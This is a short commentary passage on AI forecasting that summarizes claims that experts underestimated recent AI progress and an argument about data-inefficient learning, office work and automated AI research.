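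Todd (2026), who writes about AI forecasting, reaches a similar conclusion in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had predicted some of the slowest progress, AI experts had done somewhat better but still predicted too little, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. As a rough rule, he says, what the leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. He says his own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

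This is a good reason to expect high benchmark scores sooner than the median expert does, but a much weaker reason to expect human-like learning sooner, because a company can raise a score by training on more data. The 2016 respondents expected AI to master every Atari game years later than it did, and their forecast for when it would learn half of the games in 20 minutes was too early.

Patel thinks this gap may not hold the companies back. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* he argues that much office work consists of common tasks, which companies can train for in advance, even if inefficiently. He doubts that this training will be enough for jobs full of unfamiliar problems, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

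Patel says the companies plan to handle the harder jobs by automating AI research and having the automated researchers find a way to learn from less data. If that works, improving what AI systems can do could speed up progress on how they learn. He leaves open whether systems that learn so inefficiently can solve the problem.
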